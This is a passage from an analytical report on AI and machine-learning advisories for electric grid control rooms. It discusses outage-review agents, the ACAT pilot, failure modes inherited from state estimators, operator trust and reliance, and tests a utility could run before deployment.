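One of these is GridOptions, which recommends ways to prevent congestion over the next 24 hours and leaves the operator in full control. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls it one of the first AI decision-support tools deployed in a control room and says such deployment is still at an early stage.

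CAISO has gone further with outage requests. Its reliability coordinator, RC West, receives more than 700 new requests a day, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Khuhro says in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a 2026 conference panel, that AI agents now review more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. Other agents answer questions about operating procedures and alert staff to problems with critical outages. Human reviewers still make the final decision. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system, and he reports its speed but not its error rate.

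Other projects are at an earlier stage. EPRI (2026), the electricity research institute, has opened an alarm-triage tool called aLLarMa for testing. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents an alarm dashboard that runs an AI model on the utility's own computers. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the U.S. Department of Energy is funding real-time tools to support operators. In October 2026, PJM held its first summit on applying AI to its own work, as Khan (2026) reports in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes trained models that forecast battery charge and large flexible loads, but lists real-time optimisation and operator support only as potential uses.

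Vendors advertise many more AI features for energy management systems. Idaho National Laboratory catalogues them, but its *A.I. Analyses* warns that the entries reflect vendors' claims, so they are weak evidence of what operators use. The 2024 judgement is out of date for outage review, but it still appears to hold for real-time contingency analysis, which tests thousands of possible equipment losses every few minutes.

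### The argument from precedent

The case for expecting trouble has three premises:

1. Operators discounted state estimator and RTCA results because the results were wrong or unusable.
2. Advisories will share those faults.
3. Operators will judge advisories in the same way.

If all three are true, advisories risk the same loss of credibility.

The Berkeley interviews support the claim about why operators discounted the older tools, but the blackout investigations mostly found that nobody had looked at the results or that the tools were idle or not working. A machine-learning advisory could also go unread, sit idle or stop working even if nobody distrusted it, so a utility that improved only its accuracy would leave much of the problem unsolved.

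Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, reach a similar view from decades of control-room experience. They list six attributes a new tool needs before operators will accept it. Besides being accurate, the tool must address a real problem, resolve it without ambiguity, present a clear message, be available around the clock and let the operator take manual control if it malfunctions. RTCA at Imperial Irrigation District fell short on presenting a clear message, and MISO's state estimator in 2003 fell short on availability.

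### Faults that advisories inherit

A machine-learning advisory needs a description of the present grid, which it usually takes from the state estimator and the network model. If the model shows an open line as closed, a neural network that reads the estimated flows will start from the wrong state, just as RTCA would.

This weakness does not depend on machine learning. Bannmüller, Cunat and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives*, write that tools for recommending remedial actions are prone to model inaccuracies and may miss important constraints that nobody has modelled. They propose offering the operator several different switching plans and using the operator's feedback to improve them. This improved the suggestions on two standard test networks, with 57 and 118 buses. The method helps when the operator knows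 about the missing constraint, but not when every plan relies on the same wrong switch position.

Trained models could also reduce these faults. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from erroneous input data, and that some problems could go undetected for more than six months. It is developing a tool, partly based on machine learning, to find such errors, and suggests a similar tool for telemetry that does not match its source's usual behaviour. A control room using such tools would be correcting the data that made operators doubt RTCA. A language-model agent might also trace a failed solution to a particular line, as MISO's engineer did in 2003, but someone would still have to phone the line's owner.

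The changing network is a separate problem, because even a small grid has more configurations than training data can easily cover. A grid of 200 lines with at most three out of service has 1,333,501 possible configurations, and each needs its own set of contingency results. RC West's territory has about 3,000 outages active at once, so today's exact combination has almost certainly never occurred before.

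A trained model does not need to have seen every grid configuration, because an outage 500 miles away barely affects most lines. Developers can also simulate many configurations for training. But the model has to stay accurate in unusual conditions, when operators most need help, and an average score can hide poor accuracy in those conditions. A model that is right 99% of the time on ordinary days and 70% of the time on the 2% of days with unusual outages has an overall accuracy of 98.4%.

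*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents in four fields, including power systems, and finds in all four a lack of safety guarantees when conditions differ from those in training. It also notes that an agent's errors can accumulate from step to step. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right 82% of the time.

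Language models have some faults that RTCA never had. At the conference panel, PNNL's Alex Anderson said they could invent data classes or write a query in the wrong language. More capable models should make fewer such mistakes, but they would not supply missing telemetry.

### An answer where a solver would have failed

When a power flow program fails to converge, the operator knows that something needs attention. Many trained models return a number for any input, so the operator may get no such warning.

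The circuit from the discussion of unsolved contingencies shows how. It can deliver at most 500 MW over one line with a reactance of 0.10 per unit. Imagine a simple model that learns the voltage at the load from three solved cases and fits a smooth curve through them:

| Load (MW) | Power flow solution | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98% | 98% |
| 300 | 95% | 95% |
| 400 | 89% | 89% |
| 550 | No solution | 77% |

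At 550 MW the voltage would collapse, but the curve gives 77% of nominal. An operator would see a severe low-voltage violation instead of an unsolved contingency, and might plan to switch in capacitors after the loss rather than act beforehand. Developers can prevent this by training the model to recognise cases with no solution, or by also running the power flow.

An estimator's failure to solve can also reveal bad input data, and a model that always returns an answer would remove that evidence. In 2003, the state estimator would not solve with the Stuart–Atlanta line in service, which led MISO's engineer to suspect that the line was out. If a trained model had filled in a plausible state for the region, contingency analysis could have kept running, and staff would have had less reason to look for a wrong line status. Operators would have had results for Cleveland sooner, which might have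 been worth the risk, but only if the display had also shown that the conventional estimator had failed.

### Checking recommendations with a power flow

Conventional software can test an advisory's recommendation before an operator sees it, an advantage the older tools lack. In PNNL's design, as Khuhro describes it, language-model agents call ordinary power flow programs. An agent follows roughly the steps an operator would. It looks for overloads and voltage violations, identifies the transfer paths, checks reactive limits and generator settings, and reruns contingency analysis with the recommended action in place. Khuhro does not report how many recommendations this check rejected or how many bad ones it passed.

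*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes a controller that also uses a short forward simulation to choose between candidate actions. The candidates come from sensitivity factors, an optimiser and libraries of switching plans. The optimiser, which proposes changes in generation, uses the DC approximation, so a control room would need to run a full AC check before relying on its proposals where voltage matters.

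Fully checking ten candidate actions against the western coordinator's 9,000 contingencies requires 90,000 simulations. At a thirtieth of a second each, these would take 50 minutes on one processor, or one minute on 50 processors.

The power flow check catches the trained model's mistakes but not errors in the network model. For example, 100 of 1,000 recommendations might not work on the real grid, 80 because the trained model chose badly and 20 because the network model has a wrong switch position or rating. A perfect check would reject the 80 and pass the 20, cutting the share of bad recommendations from 10% to about 2%. But the remaining errors are the kind that made operators doubt RTCA, and operators would now see those recommendations marked as checked.

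Checking also covers only what the advisory proposes. If a trained model picks 500 of 9,000 contingencies for simulation and leaves out a dangerous one, there is no result to check for that contingency. Software could reduce this risk by also simulating a different 500 of the omitted contingencies on each run, which would cover all 8,500 in 17 runs, or 85 minutes at one run every five minutes. That would reveal a dangerous contingency that the model keeps leaving out, though perhaps too late for the operator on shift.

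*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual paper, argues that a generative model with an external checker still only proposes actions. Something else must decide which proposals are acceptable, enforce hard limits (which an instruction in a prompt cannot do), monitor the results and provide a fallback. In a control room, the operator and the contingency program already do much of this work, so a solver-checked advisory fits existing practice better than an autonomous controller would. But the advisory can then be no more credible than the contingency program that checks it.

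### The ACAT pilot

PNNL tested an early recommender, the AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT), before solver-checked agents became common. ACAT is a neural network that recommends a sequence of actions to clear violations found by contingency analysis. Wenskovitch and colleagues had one participant, a research engineer with control-room experience, work through six scenarios over three partial days. Trials lasted about ten minutes and alternated between working with and without ACAT.

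The researchers measured workload through heart-rate variability, which falls as mental effort rises, and trust through a questionnaire after each trial. The participant's workload was slightly higher with ACAT early in the trials. His completion times did not differ significantly, partly because he often disregarded the recommendations. He trusted ACAT less than the written procedures on every component of trust in five of the six scenarios. He said he had not seen enough of the tool to judge its reliability, and its recommendations often departed from normal operating practice.

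*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), which covers the same tool, also sets out two performance scores. One adds up how far equipment remains outside its limits, and the other measures how much the operator changed to reach that state. These scores help separate justified rejection from disuse, because an operator who ignores the advice and still leaves the grid secure with few changes has lost nothing.

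The pilot is consistent with the idea that operators would judge advisories by the same standards as older tools, but it cannot establish this because it involved only one engineer using an unfinished prototype. His distrust also seems reasonable, since Wenskovitch and colleagues found serious limitations in the tool. They suggest that developers may have to improve its performance as well as its transparency to gain trust.

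### Too little reliance, or too much

Operators could also trust an advisory more than it deserves. On one afternoon in 2003, FirstEnergy's staff relied too much on one tool and too little on another. In an experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer, students relied too much on the less accurate of two aids, even with feedback. The record of the older tools therefore does not support a simple prediction that operators will be sceptical.

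People's reliance on a tool can also change as they use it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They suggest that people may come to accept more advice without checking it, ignore more of it, or learn when it is right. They cite earlier studies in which people relied less on an algorithm after it made early mistakes.

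Their paper defines four effects that a trial should separate. Invented figures for a control room show why. The percentages are the share of violations that comparable operators handle correctly at the same date:

| Operators' experience with the advisory | Handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Have it today for the first time | 88% |
| Have had it for six months | 83% |
| Had it for six months and lost it today | 74% |

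The immediate effect is a gain of 8 percentage points. Repeated use reduces this by 5 points (the habituation effect), leaving a gain of 3 after six months. Operators who have come to depend on the advisory do 6 points worse without it than operators who never had it (the skilling effect). A one-week trial would find only the gain of 8. The loss of 6 would appear when the advisory failed, perhaps in the same storm that stopped the state estimator.

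To measure these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the tool throughout, giving others no tool, and having the rest start or stop using it at staggered times. They show that the common alternative of giving each person the tool for some decisions and not for others produces biased estimates when behaviour changes with use. The ACAT pilot alternated in this way, so seeing ACAT's recommendations in one trial could have changed how a participant worked in the next trial without it. A control room may have too few operators for a staggered study, but several utilities could run one together on training simulators.

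Whether operators doubt or over-trust an advisory probably depends on which errors they can see. A recommendation to open a breaker that is already open is obviously wrong and does little harm, but if the advisory recommends moving 150 MW of generation when the grid needs 220 MW, the advice looks reasonable and leaves the grid insecure. Operators could learn to doubt the advisory because of the harmless error and still accept the dangerous one. They could at least name many causes of bad RTCA results, such as a missing automatic scheme, whereas a neural network's errors may have no cause that an operator can learn to recognise. ERCOT also says that experts hesitate to trust models whose reasoning they cannot follow, and it favours techniques that show which inputs influenced a result.

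On the other hand, recommended actions give operators feedback that contingency warnings do not. Suppose line A carries 300 MW, line B carries 320 MW, and losing A would move 40% of its flow to B. Line B would then carry 440 MW, against a limit of 400 MW. An advisory recommends a change in generation and predicts that it will reduce A to 260 MW and B to 290 MW, for a post-contingency flow of 394 MW. The operator makes the change, and the meters settle at 280 MW and 310 MW. The post-contingency flow would now be 422 MW, still above the limit, and the operator knows within minutes that the advice fell short. The 40% figure remains untested until line A trips, but the operator has checked the rest of the prediction against the meters.

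Precedent therefore suggests that advisories that repeat estimator and model errors will probably lose credibility only with operators who can spot those errors. Other operators may trust the advisories too much, especially if the advisories keep producing answers after the conventional tools have stopped.

### What to test before deployment

The failures of the older tools suggest four tests that a utility could run before operators see an advisory:

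| Test | Method | A result that should delay deployment |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per shift | Run the advisory for a month without showing it to operators, while engineers review its warnings | More false warnings than operators have time to check on a busy shift |
| Behaviour on bad input | Replay saved cases with deliberate errors in the data | Confident wrong advice with no sign of trouble |
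| Visible failure | Stop the estimator, freeze its data or present a network unlike those in training | Advice that looks current and normal |
| Agreement with real outages | Compare predicted flows with the meters after lines go out of service | Errors large enough to hide an overload |

A month of 12-hour shifts is enough to estimate the rate of false warnings fairly well. If engineers find 300 false warnings in 60 shifts, the average is five per shift, with a margin of about 0.6 either way if the warnings are independent. Warnings often share a cause, so the true margin is wider. The utility should report the busiest shifts separately, because an average of five could include a storm shift with 80.

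The same month would provide much less evidence about misses. If 80 real violations occurred and the advisory caught them all, its true miss rate could still be almost 4%. The panel that Khuhro describes recommended comparing AI results with those of conventional methods, and repeating the comparison for each use and area instead of assuming that a good result carries over. But if engineers use RTCA as the standard, they will count an advisory as correct when it repeats RTCA's mistakes, so some cases also need an independent check of the network model.

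For the bad-input test, engineers can take a saved estimator case and change a switch status, freeze a meter, double a line's reactance or remove a remedial action scheme. If the advisory can't find the right answer, it can warn that the data conflict or decline to make a recommendation. Engineers should record how many times it gives wrong advice without a warning. Utilities should also test wrong ratings, which will probably cause the most failures of this kind.

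The visible-failure test has to cover the operator's screen as well as the support team's logs. MISO's staff took more than an hour and a half to notice that their estimator had stopped running automatically. An advisory should show the time of the last good estimator solution it used, and clear or mark its advice once that solution is too old. Al-Refai and colleagues recommend defining the conditions in which an AI system is meant to work, detecting when they no longer hold, and switching to a safe fallback. For an advisory, one such condition could be that the current network resembles those in its training data, and the fallback could be the ordinary RTCA display.

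Of these tests, only comparison with real outages does not depend on another program being right. As with RTCA, planned outages would supply many cases but few overloads, so the utility should also save the advisory's last output before every unplanned trip. Tests on a utility's own data are more useful than a developer's score on a standard network. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), which presents a decision-support system for transmission control rooms, comes with software that builds its benchmark from the adopter's own measurements.

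All four tests require a record of the advisory's inputs, version and output. Many utilities may not have one. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert interviewed for the article said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. The northeastern utility that had not saved its state estimator cases had the same problem.
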